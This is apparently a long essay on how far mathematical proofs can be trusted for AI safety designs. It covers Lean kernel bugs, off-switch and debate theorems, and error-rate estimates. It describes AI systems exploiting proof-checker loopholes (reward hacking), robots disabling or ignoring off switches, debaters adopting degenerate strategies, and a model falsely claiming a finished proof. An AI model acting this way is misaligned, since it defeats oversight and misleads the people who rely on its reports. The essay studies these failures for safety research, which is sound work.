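Ordinary users were unlikely to trigger the bug by accident, because the part of Lean that processes their definitions checks these expressions and catches the mistake. To trigger it, someone had to write a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel. The developers had a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report, and anyone can rerun old proofs through the corrected kernel. But training that rewards an AI system whenever Lean accepts its proof also rewards it for finding such loopholes, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect systems trained this way to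 exploit them.

Independent checkers of Lean proofs reduce the risk. One of them, Chris Bailey's nanoda, did check the phantom parameter. Even so, a week-old version passed the Collatz file because of an unrelated bug. The file had an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted, in the same place that the kernel ignored. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug shortly before. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same flaw as the kernel because its developer had copied that part of the kernel's design.

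A second checker therefore helps only if its faults differ from those of the first. Suppose each of two checkers has a 1 in 100 chance of wrongly accepting a false proof. If their bugs are unrelated, the proof has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing both. If one checker is a copy of the other, the chance is still 1 in 100. Neither figure applies to a false proof that someone has built to pass both, as in the Collatz case.

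For proofs from an untrusted source, Lean's developers recommend comparator. The reviewer writes the statement in one file, and comparator checks that the author's file proves exactly that statement, using only axioms from a permitted list. Comparator also missed the phantom-parameter bug, so Lean (2026) strongly recommends that anyone who might face malicious proofs also use the latest version of nanoda. Lean's sample settings leave nanoda off. A team with one attempt should rerun the latest versions of both on the whole theory just before it acts, in case someone has fixed a bug since the last run.

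### Assumptions outside the proof

A verified program still depends on hardware and on other software that nobody has verified. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs of correctness and found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found no mistakes in the verified protocols.

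The systems were research prototypes and the study is now old, but more recent bugs fit the same pattern. A researcher who tested a program with a Lean proof found two bugs, both outside what the proof covered. One let an attacker make the program unavailable, which no specification had ruled out. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, which runs Lean programs and is separate from the kernel. By contrast, the flaw in Zyzzyva was in the protocol itself, where machine checking works best. Verification seems to remove most errors of that kind and leave those outside what the proof covers.

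Assumptions can also go unexamined in pure theory. Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem concerns two people who begin with the same beliefs and then see different evidence. They must assign the same probability to an event if their current probabilities for it are common knowledge, meaning that both know the two numbers, both know that the other knows them, and so on. Axiom's software found a gap in the proof, an assumption that Aumann had stated but not proved. QOSHE reports that later work built on the theorem in information economics, platform design and the merger guidelines used in US antitrust cases. The assumption may well be true, but that work relied on it without anyone having checked it formally.

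An author who formalizes a proof in Lean must prove each claim the proof relies on or state it explicitly as an assumption. But Lean can't establish that an assumption about the world is true. For example, it can't show that two real people began with the same beliefs, that a disk keeps what a program writes to it, or that a trained AI system resembles the idealized agent in an alignment theorem. The reviewer needs separate evidence for each of these assumptions.

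### Beliefs that nobody has proved

Other assumptions are mathematical statements that experts believe but have not proved. Cryptography depends on them, because a security reduction offers no protection if the problem it assumes is hard turns out to be easy.

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms, so the public cannot yet tell which assumptions failed or how badly. The companies see no immediate danger to the public and say the newer post-quantum standards are unaffected, but both plan to adopt those standards by mid-2027. Security proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, so rechecking the proofs would not have revealed a weakness in those problems.

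AI systems also disproved several famous conjectures in 2026. Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n, staying below n^(1+δ) for any fixed δ above zero once n is large enough. Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026) reports that ChatGPT disproved this on 20 May, using a 1960s theorem in number theory.

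The Jacobian conjecture is about functions that move points around in space according to polynomial formulas. A function's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or squeezes space around each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another function can always send every point back to where it started. Smithsonian's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) describes how Levent Alpöge, using Claude Fable 5, found a counterexample in July:

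```
F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),
               y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),
               2x − 3x²y − x³z )
```

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the function sends (0, 2, −16), (1, −1, 5) and (−1, 2, 8) all to (0, 2, 0), so it has no inverse. Anyone can check this in a few minutes, yet the conjecture had stood in its modern form since 1939. The conjecture could still be true in two dimensions.

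In November OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, and Lean has checked the proof. The conjecture was that the number of edges needed to travel between any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron grows at most polynomially with the number of its sides. Mathematicians had turned to this weaker version after Francisco Santos disproved a stronger one in 2010.

Overturned conjectures are a biased sample of what experts believe, so these three failures may make expert belief look less reliable than it is. The Columbia mathematician Andrew Blumberg considered the Jacobian result much less of an achievement than a proof would have been, because a single example can disprove a conjecture while a proof has to cover every case. If AI systems find counterexamples more easily than proofs, they will tend to settle false conjectures before true ones.

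Suppose experts believe 100 conjectures, and 90 of them are true. If AI systems quickly disprove half of the false ones and prove 5% of the true ones, they settle five false conjectures and four or five true ones. At least half of the settled conjectures are false, even though the experts were right about 90% of the full list.

Surprises also get more attention than confirmations. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November confirmed what most mathematicians expected. So did a less famous paper in OpenAI's October release, listed in *OpenAI Math Collection* as "Exact derandomization of logarithmic space". The paper concludes that programs with very little memory can solve the same problems without making random choices.

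Conjectures also differ in how strongly people believe them, from firm predictions to little more than questions that someone wanted colleagues to work on. Age makes the sample harder to interpret too. Conjectures with easy proofs became theorems long ago, which could leave a larger share of false ones among those still open, but those with easy counterexamples have also gone. Measuring how reliable expert belief is would require asking experts for probabilities in advance and then following every conjecture they rated, including the ones that stay open.

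Even a good average would not be enough for a one-attempt design that depends on a particular conjecture. The designers would need to know how thoroughly people had searched for counterexamples to that conjecture, and whether the design could work without it.

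## How theorems about safe AI agents have held up

Some theorems about AI agents are old enough for other researchers to have tested them. The five below concern an ideal agent, an off switch and debates between AI systems. None of them is known to be false, but few people seem to have checked the proofs closely. Most of the problems came from the theorems' assumptions or from how people read them.

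### AIXI and an empty kind of optimality

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, is a mathematical ideal of a rational agent. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It doesn't know what environment it is in, so it considers every environment a computer program could generate, gives more weight to shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest weighted average of future reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly. Its theorems are about earning reward, not safety, but they matter here because they were meant to describe very capable agents that nobody could build and test.

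In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), Hutter proved that AIXI's policy, its rule for choosing actions, is Pareto optimal, meaning no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The proof is short. AIXI's policy is defined to have the highest weighted average reward across environments. Every environment has positive weight, so a policy that did better in one environment and no worse in the rest would have a higher average, which contradicts the definition.

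Thirteen years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. For example, if a policy always presses the left button, any rival that does better in some environment must at some point press the right button there. Another environment is identical up to that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent presses left and 0 forever if it doesn't. A simple program can generate this environment, so it belongs to the class, and the rival does worse in it. The same argument works for any policy, including one that tries to earn as little reward as possible.

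Hutter's theorem and proof are still correct. Hutter had presented Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an optimal agent, but every agent turned out to satisfy it. By the grades used earlier, anyone who took AIXI's Pareto optimality as evidence that it performs well had misread the theorem's statement.

AIXI also gets the highest possible score on the weighted average, which Hutter and Shane Legg proposed as a measure of intelligence. But the weights depend on the programming language used to measure program length. Leike and Hutter built a "dogmatic" set of weights that favours one environment. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows some chosen policy, but gives no further reward once the agent deviates. With these weights, AIXI follows the chosen policy for as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from doing so. Because it never deviates, it never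 learns that deviating would not end its rewards. If the chosen policy predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI sticks with it, although flipping a coin would get half of them right.

"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" concludes that "no nontrivial and non-subjective optimality results for AIXI remain". An agent that explores more than AIXI can meet a weaker standard, which requires its average performance to approach the best possible in the long run. This is a poor standard for a design that gets one attempt, because "best possible" means best from wherever the agent has ended up. An agent can therefore meet the standard by falling into a trap that no policy could escape. It may also have to try actions that it expects to greatly reduce its reward.

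### Why an uncertain robot leaves its off switch alone

A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether uncertainty about the goal removes this reason. Their robot's goal is to do what the human wants, but it doesn't know exactly what that is. It can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

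Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because a rational human who knows the action's value allows it only when it is good.

The robot does best by waiting. The general theorem is that waiting is never worse than the alternatives when the human is rational, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This is because the robot learns about what the human wants from the human's choice.

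The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident or the human less reliable. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which beats acting as long as e is below 40%. But if the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10e, so waiting is better only if the human is wrong less than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not give the toddler an off switch.

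Their calculations for imperfect humans assume that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that human errors follow a particular formula. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions "typically not realistic" and works out what the robot will do for any beliefs and any pattern of errors.

The main theorem is easy to confirm, but the paper has a slip in its proof of a corollary, which says that a robot with no uncertainty should wait only if the human is perfectly rational. The formula for the robot's incentive to wait reverses the cases for good and bad actions. As printed, the incentive would never be negative, so the robot could always wait, which contradicts the corollary. Swapping the cases fixes the proof.

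### When the human cannot see everything

The theorem also assumes that the human knows what the action is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and lets the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. The AI then has new reasons to disable the switch, even though it still has the same goal as the human.

A small example shows how that can happen. The robot sees a circle or a square, the human sees red or blue, and all four combinations are equally likely. The two cannot talk. The action is worth:

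| | Human sees red | Human sees blue |
|---|---|---|
| Robot sees a circle | +6 | −6 |
| Robot sees a square | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always waits, the human has to judge by colour alone. Red averages +2.5, so the human allows the action, and blue averages −0.5, so the human switches the robot off. The average result is (6 − 1) / 4 = 1.25. The pair does better if the robot waits when it sees a circle and acts without asking when it sees a square. The human can then infer from being asked that the shape is a circle, and so allows the action on red and stops it on blue. This raises the average to (6 + 0 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 2.5, which is higher than under any other plan.

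If the robot could tell the human which shape it saw, waiting would average 2.75 and the robot would have no reason to bypass the human. But a very capable AI system may see a great deal that it can't explain to its operators in time.

### Carey's sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot whose programmers may have made a mistake. The robot is given the human's goals except for one number, θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A safe action is worth 1. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, so it either gains 2 or loses 50. There is a 10% chance that the programmers typed a plus sign instead of the minus, in which case the robot values the risky action at 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54.

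A robot with the sign error always prefers the risky action, regardless of what the human tells it or what it believes about θ. In 5% of cases, the robot has the error and θ is 1, so the human loses 50. Those cases alone lower the average by 2.5. Even if every other case earned the maximum of 2, the average would be −0.6.

An off switch does not help if the robot decides whether to obey it. The faulty robot expects at least 2 from carrying on and 0 from shutting down, so it carries on. It is uncertain about θ, as the off-switch theorem requires, but certain about the formula, which is wrong. The theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs about the human's goals are correct given the evidence, and no amount of evidence will make them correct if the formula is wrong.

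Carey also tried some repairs. Hard-coding the robot to obey the switch works in the simplest version. The human orders the safe action and shuts the robot down if it disobeys, which gives an average of 0.9. But if the robot can avoid the situations in which the switch works, the faulty robot avoids them. Another repair gives the robot as much reward for shutting down as it would expect from continuing. Whether the robot avoids the switch then depends on whether doing so slightly lowers or slightly raises its reward. It could easily raise it, since the robot might find another use for the switch's parts.

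None of this contradicts Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, and Carey says that their theorems do apply if the programmers have made no errors. But people want an off switch mainly for when the programmers have made errors. Carey recommends a shutdown module small enough to verify rigorously, which should work even when much of the rest of the system is wrong. The designers would then have less to prove, but they would still have to make sure that the system had no reason to remove the module.

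### Debate and the arguments nobody can check

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI safety via debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue about a question too hard for a human to judge directly, and the human judges the debate. The three researchers proved that if both systems argue as well as possible, a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

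One way to run such a debate is to repeatedly halve the computation in dispute. Suppose one debater claims a long computation ends in "yes". That debater states what was in the computer's memory at the halfway point, and the opponent says which half contains a mistake. They repeat this with that half. After 30 rounds, the debaters have narrowed a dispute over a billion steps to a single step, which the judge can check.

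The opponent has to know which half is wrong, and the 2018 theorem guarantees this by assuming both debaters have unlimited computing power. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described the "obfuscated arguments problem", which can arise without that assumption. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras illustrate the problem with prime numbers in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Suppose x is the product of two huge primes, and a dishonest debater claims that x is prime. The debater splits the numbers between 1 and x into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. A quick test shows both debaters that x is not prime, so they know at least one of these claims is false. But to identify a false one, the honest debater would have to factor x, and the security of RSA encryption depends on nobody being able to do that. The problem also arises in practice, as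 Barnes found in experiments with people.

### A debate theorem in Lean

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoided the problem by making the first debater write out the whole argument in steps that a human could check. The opponent points to one step, and the judge checks only that one. In the paper's example, an AI system reviews research on caffeine and learning, and excludes a study because it predicts three quarters of human raters would call the study flawed. If the opponent objects, the question goes to actual raters, and the first debater wins if roughly three quarters agree.

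Under the paper's main theorem, the judge reaches the right answer at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate can raise this figure. The theorem assumes a limit on how much small errors in human judgement accumulate. If the probability of each human answer changes by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer can change by at most K times that amount. The number of human answers the judge needs grows with K² but not with the length of the argument. Even with K = 1, using the constants printed in the paper, the judge needs about 20 million answers to the one disputed question.

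Irving led a formalization of this theorem in Lean. In Irving (2023), *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, he calls it "a fairly simple theorem" and the paper "just a baby step". The code's documentation, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, reports no error in the paper, but says that the Lean version uses a slightly different form of the assumption about K, which makes the theorem slightly stronger. The code covers correctness and the number of questions asked, but not how much memory the debaters need. Its constants also differ from the printed ones, and the paper advises readers who are unsure to trust those in Lean. So formalization confirmed the theorem but changed some numbers that someone building a system would have needed to get right.

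### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 protocol is meant to handle obfuscated arguments without anyone writing out the whole argument. A prover splits a claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives the probability that each one is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and labels its estimate too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. Suppose one of 100 subclaims is false and the prover can't identify it. The estimator can give each a 99% chance of being true. The subclaim that the prover picks is almost certainly true, so the estimate is off by only one percentage point and the prover earns almost nothing.

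In the protocol from Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), an honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims change the probability of the conclusion even less. Many good arguments are not stable. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims, lowering the probability of each from 100% to 99% lowers that of the conclusion to about 90%. Barnes pointed out in a comment on the work that the stability requirement rules out any proof that needs every step to be correct. She was impressed by the technical work but did not think the protocol solved her original examples.

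The theorem needs stability only so that honest provers can win. Dishonest provers still do badly without it, so an unstable argument makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. However, the paper makes arguments stable by taking a majority vote over independent pieces of evidence, and safety does depend on that independence. If eleven independent sources are each right 90% of the time, the majority is wrong about three times in 10,000. If all eleven copied the same source, the majority is wrong one time in ten. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that the protocol cannot check whether the evidence is independent. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post, tries to state this problem precisely, but its author says no specialist had checked it.

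The theorem also puts only a loose limit on the computing power the estimator needs. This is "comparable" to the prover's in the sense that the ratio stays manageable as questions get longer, but the bound contains the factor 2²𐞥, where q is the number of subclaims per round. If a full argument has n² steps for a question of length n and the stability parameter is 0.1, q is about 12,800 (taking the unspecified constant in its formula as 1). The factor is then 2 to the power 25,600. The estimator could need far less computing power, since this is only an upper bound. The proof also shows only that a good strategy for the estimator exists. Constructing one by the proof's method requires the true answers, so developers would have to hope that training finds a good strategy by itself.

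In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models as provers and estimators, and the models settled into degenerate strategies. Some exploited weaknesses in the estimator, and others stopped conveying useful information. Better training might have worked, so the test doesn't refute the debate protocol, but it shows that a theorem about the best strategies may not describe what trained systems do.

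Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally able AI systems, one of which tells the truth. They offer protocols that use a single AI system but assume, among other things, that the result would stay the same if a small share of the human answers changed. If the result can survive errors in 1% of the answers, a judge who checks 299 of them at random has a 95% chance of catching a system that falsified more than 1%. But in one of their motivating examples, a legal contract in which every passage must be correct, a single bad passage changes the result, so the assumption fails unless somebody builds in redundancy.

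### Proposals to rest safety on proof

Other researchers want proofs about whole AI systems and their effects on the world. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that the only way to guarantee that AI is safe is to build systems that provably meet human requirements. They expected AI to do much of the work of finding the proofs. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Tegmark, Omohundro and many others set out a framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Its world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, its safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and its verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

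Andrew Dickson objected that nobody can verify a model of the physical world the way a proof assistant verifies code. A program's behaviour follows from its text and the rules of its language, but no comparable text determines how a disease spreads or a crowd reacts. Proponents reply that the world model doesn't have to be exact because it can be deliberately pessimistic, and that the guarantee can bound the probability of harm without ruling harm out.

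The example of a braking car supports both positions. On dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.7, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs about 29 metres to stop. A proof that it always stops within 30 metres is correct for dry road but does not apply on ice, where the coefficient may be 0.1 and the car needs about 204 metres. Dickson is right that no proof can establish what the road will be like, but the proponents are right that a designer can assume ice everywhere and prove a weaker but more dependable result, though the car would have to drive more slowly.

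The pessimistic approach works for brakes because engineers know that friction matters and roughly how low it can go. For an AI system that can persuade people, write software or design molecules, nobody knows all the factors that matter, let alone the worst value of each. The framework therefore looks most promising for narrow systems in well-understood settings. Neither paper proves a safety theorem about a powerful AI system, so this approach has no track record yet.

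### Whether the proofs or the assumptions failed

| Theorem | Status of the theorem | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI is Pareto optimal (2002) | True | Every other policy is too |
| An uncertain robot defers to a rational human (2016) | True | The robot's model may be wrong, or the human may lack information |
| Debate can settle any question in PSPACE (2018) | No error known | It needs debaters with unlimited computing power |
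| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | Proved in Lean, with different constants | Someone must write out the full argument |
| Prover-estimator debate (2025) | No error known | Many arguments are not stable |

In this record, assumptions have caused more trouble than proofs, whereas in OCB2 and XCB the reasoning itself was wrong. But five theorems are far too few to give an error rate. As with the five famous theorems that people have formalized, finding no false statement among five still allows a true rate of up to 45%. These five are also some of the best known, not a random sample.

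Assumptions are also easier to criticize. Authors usually state them near the start of a paper, and a critic can reject them without reading the proof. Finding an error in a proof takes much more work. Apart from Hutter's, these theorems are at most ten years old, which is less time than it took to find most of the errors in the earlier table. The proofs for AIXI and the off-switch game are only a few lines long. A theory detailed enough to support a real design would need much longer proofs, with more places where an error could occur.

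Formalizing more of alignment theory would help catch errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in their paper on prover-estimator debate, thank the proof checker Lean for refusing to accept Irving's "incomplete understandings of earlier versions of the proof". But lunatic at large reports in *lunatic at large's shortform* that Lean's main library contains almost no game theory, so anyone who wants to formalize results like the off-switch theorem may have to write the basic definitions first. AI systems can do some of this work, with mixed results so far. *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* concerns a Lean-checked result about how agents might summarize the world. In the discussion under it, one commenter describes trying to get a similar proof from the AI model Fable, which claimed success after about two weeks. When the commenter asked for a formal version, Fable found and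 fixed flaws dozens of times, and the commenter gave up after another week.

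## Calculating the confidence a one-attempt design deserves

Anyone who has to approve a one-attempt design needs an estimate of how likely it is to work. A proof can't supply that estimate alone, because the proof may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, gave a simple rule for taking this into account. They were writing about physics experiments that might destroy the Earth, so their version gives the probability of a catastrophe. Turned round to give the probability of safety, it reads:

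```
P(safe) = P(safe | sound) × P(sound) + P(safe | unsound) × P(unsound)
```

The vertical bar means "given that". A theory counts as sound here if every theorem the design needs is true, so a flawed proof of a true theorem does not make the theory unsound.

Suppose a design has a 99.9% chance of being safe if the theory behind it is sound. Reviewers think the theory is 90% likely to be sound, and that the design has a 50% chance of being safe if it isn't. Then P(safe) is 0.999 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or about 95%. Nearly all of the 5% risk comes from the chance that the theory is unsound. Raising the 99.9% to 99.9999% with a stronger theorem that is just as likely to be sound would hardly change the result.

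### The floor on failure

The chance of failure is at least P(failure | unsound) × P(unsound), which is 5% in that example. Ord and colleagues consider a report in which the estimated chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. If the report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument is one in a thousand, the true chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate.

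They used retractions in biomedicine to estimate the chance of a flaw. Under one statistical model, journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treated this range as a minimum, since many serious flaws never lead to a retraction.

Longer arguments are more likely to contain an error. Physicists had calculated that the chance of the RHIC particle collider producing a form of matter that would consume the Earth was less than two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be 0.3%, which is more than a million times the risk they had calculated.

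The argument did have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions have not destroyed the Earth, but nobody would be around to notice if they had. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years. The conclusion still held, because their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower.

Ord and colleagues acknowledge that when a report gives a middling estimate of a danger, doubt about its argument can mean the danger is smaller than claimed. But when an estimate is already close to zero, the truth can't be much lower, so doubt can only raise the estimate. Similarly, doubt about a theory that promises near-certain safety can only lower the confidence it deserves.

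Gwern's essay *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* applies the idea to mathematics. Even a proof that some disaster is impossible leaves a risk, because the proof may be wrong. Gwern worries less about bad proofs of true theorems than about false theorems that people believe, which "could lead to extinction". The essay's anecdotes suggest that results are usually right even when their proofs are wrong. Bergman's reviews are less comforting, since 11 of the 28 papers with errors had a false result.

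### Twenty new theorems

A design might need 20 new theorems, each from a different paper. If each theorem has the same chance p of being false and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are true is (1 − p)²⁰.

| Chance that each is false | Where the rate comes from | Chance that all 20 are true |
|---|---|---|
| 13.1% | False results in 11 of the 84 papers Bergman reviewed | 6% |
| 4.6% | 1,109 papers marked "refuted" out of about 24,000 in *Formal Papers* | 39% |
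| 1% | Half of the project's mathematics marks are right and it missed nothing | 82% |
| 0.1% | The low end of the estimate for biomedical retractions | 98% |

None of these rates is reliable. The 4.6% uses the round total in DoNews, and the better figure of 4.0% would give a 44% chance that all 20 theorems are correct. Nobody has confirmed most of the marks behind either figure. No evidence from mathematics supports the 0.1%. The closest thing is a guess by an acquaintance of Lamport's, mentioned in Gwern's essay, that one result in 333 is wrong. At that rate, the chance that all 20 theorems are correct would be 94%.

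A newer count falls in the same range. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) describes a study in which researchers had GPT-6.1 Sol look for counterexamples to the main theorems of arXiv papers. The model reported major errors, meaning that a central claim needed reworking, in 5.95% of 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026. At that rate, the 20 theorems would have a 29% chance of all being free of major errors.

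The model also reported an error with a simple repair in 30% of the papers, and in another 28% a counterexample that the wording allowed but the author clearly hadn't meant to include. Only 36% had no counterexample. If the design needed 20 theorems to be true exactly as printed, the chance that all 20 were would be about one in a billion at that rate.

The rate of major errors fell to 1.5% (two of 137) in papers from August and September 2026, which would raise the chance that 20 theorems are all free of major errors to 75%. If the earlier rate still applied, a group of 137 papers would have two or fewer with major errors only about 1% of the time. Tim Gehrunger, one of the researchers, thinks some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. He adds that an AI model may be worse at finding errors in AI-generated arguments, in which case part of the improvement isn't real.

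### What happens when errors have a common cause

Errors in a theory are unlikely to be independent. One wrong sign invalidated three of OpenAI's papers. Gwern gives a bigger example from topology, where mathematicians had found a certain kind of unusual shape in dimensions 2, 6, 14, 30 and 62 and built a "cosmology" of conjectures on the assumption that the pattern continues forever. In 2009 Michael Hill, Michael Hopkins and Douglas Ravenel proved that no such shapes exist in dimension 254 or above.

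A common cause of errors makes it more likely that all 20 theorems are true, as long as the average error rate stays the same. Suppose a quarter of theories come from careless fields where 40% of theorems are false, and in the rest about 4% are false. The average is still 13.1%, but the errors are concentrated in the careless fields, so more of the other theories have none. The chance that all 20 theorems are true rises from 6% to 32%. If the 20 theorems were always either all true or all false, it would be 87%.

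At a 1% error rate per theorem, the chance that all 20 theorems are true is 99% if they are either all true or all false, 82% if their errors are independent, and 80% in the worst case, where no two are ever false at once.

Citations among the 20 theorems can also lead a reviewer to count the same doubt twice. If theorem 7 relies on theorem 3, an error in theorem 3 may invalidate both. Under the sensible rule in *Towards a Bridge Layer Between Bibliographic and Formalized Mathematical Knowledge* (2026), a reviewer judges a proof by whether its conclusion follows from the statements it cites, and counts doubt about a cited statement only against that statement. At least two of the results in Bergman's reviews were false because they relied on other people's errors. Leaving those two out lowers the error rate to 10.7% and raises the chance that all 20 theorems are correct to 10%.

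Most of the rates are also per paper. If the 20 theorems came from only five papers, each with a 13.1% chance of containing a false result, the chance that none of the five contained one would be 50%.

### More checking, fewer theorems and harmless errors

A team with one attempt would presumably check its theorems harder than a journal does. Suppose its review catches 80% of the false ones and the team repairs them correctly. The error rate then falls from 13.1% to 2.6%, and the chance that all 20 are true rises to 59%. A second review that catches 80% of what is left would bring it to 90%. If the second set of reviewers has similar blind spots and catches only half of what is left, the figure is 77%. (The repairs need checking too, as the broken repair of XCB showed.)

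The design may not need every theorem either, because authors often prove more than their main result requires. And some false theorems fail only in cases that never arise. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* includes 50 theorems, of which seven (14%) were false as printed, slightly worse than Bergman's papers. But one of the seven fails only for polynomials with no variables, and another only when a quantity equals 1, making its logarithm zero. It is hard to imagine either error breaking a design. By 2 October 2026, people had submitted accepted formal proofs of 40 of the 50 theorems, in their corrected form.

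The next table adds these adjustments one at a time.

| | Starting at 13.1% | Starting at 4.6% | Starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 theorems with no extra checks | 6% | 39% | 82% |
| A review catches 80% of the false ones | 59% | 83% | 96% |
| The design needs only eight of the theorems | 81% | 93% | 98% |
| Half of the remaining errors are harmless | 90% | 96% | 99% |

With all three adjustments, the starting rate matters much less. But an optimistic team would like to believe all three, so each needs its own evidence. The last is the riskiest because a system that searches for high-scoring plans may seek out the exceptions, as attackers do with security proofs. In that case, the team should not treat any error as harmless.

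### The other three terms

True theorems are only one of four things that have to go right. The formal or written statement must mean what the designers think it means, the assumptions must hold in the real world, and engineers must build what the theory describes. Take some illustrative values:

```
theory × statement × assumptions × implementation
 0.98  ×    0.9    ×     0.7     ×      0.9       ≈ 0.56
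```

Each value is the probability that its term holds given that the earlier terms hold, so multiplying them doesn't require independence. Raising the theory term to 1 would increase the product only to 0.57, while raising the assumptions term from 0.7 to 0.8 would increase it to 0.64. A team that is already 98% confident in its theorems should therefore work on the other terms. If it is only 39% confident in them, the product is 0.22, and it should fix the theory first.

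Two datasets provide some evidence for the statement term. In the *Annals* dataset, the AI audit found mistakes in 11 of the 50 expert-reviewed Lean statements, but nobody has found another since. FormalConjectures, a larger collection, has needed 511 corrections for 3,604 statements. A value of 0.9 therefore seems reasonable for one important statement that several people have checked, but too high for one that only its author has read.

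Nobody has measured the other two probabilities. The bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found around verified systems suggest that 0.9 for implementation is generous, at least for a research prototype. Most of the problems with theorems about AI agents came from their assumptions, which is a reason for caution but doesn't give us a rate.

Nuclear weapons better illustrate how assumptions fail when the stakes are high. Before the first test, a colleague asked the mathematician Richard Hamming to check some arithmetic. In a passage Gwern quotes, Hamming recalls learning that the answer was the probability that the bomb would ignite the whole atmosphere. The arithmetic seemed correct to him, but he had doubts about the formulas for oxygen and nitrogen because nobody could have done experiments at the energies involved. The colleague replied that he had wanted only the arithmetic checked.

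That bomb did not ignite the atmosphere. But in 1954, as Ord and colleagues recount, the Castle Bravo test released 15 megatons when its designers had predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers understood the relevant theory, but their model of the explosion left out one form of lithium, which produced most of the energy, so rechecking the calculation would have given the same wrong answer.

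The product covers only the first half of the rule, and it assumes that safety is certain when all four terms hold. The design might also work by luck after one of them fails, as RSA-OAEP did. A 10% chance of that would raise the total from 0.56 to 0.60, and a 50% chance would raise it to 0.78. People who think a powerful AI system is dangerous by default will choose a low value, while those who think such systems will probably behave well anyway will choose a high one. On the second view, though, the theory was less important in the first place.

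### Three ways to check the theory

A team could rely on human checking, add an AI audit, or formalize everything. To compare these options, the team needs to know how many errors an AI audit catches.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested AI verifiers on mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected an error. Even with eight tries at each paper, the verifiers missed about 40% of the known errors. If the tries were independent, a verifier that caught just 11% of errors on each try would do as well. So either the verifiers catch very few errors on each try, or they keep missing the same ones.

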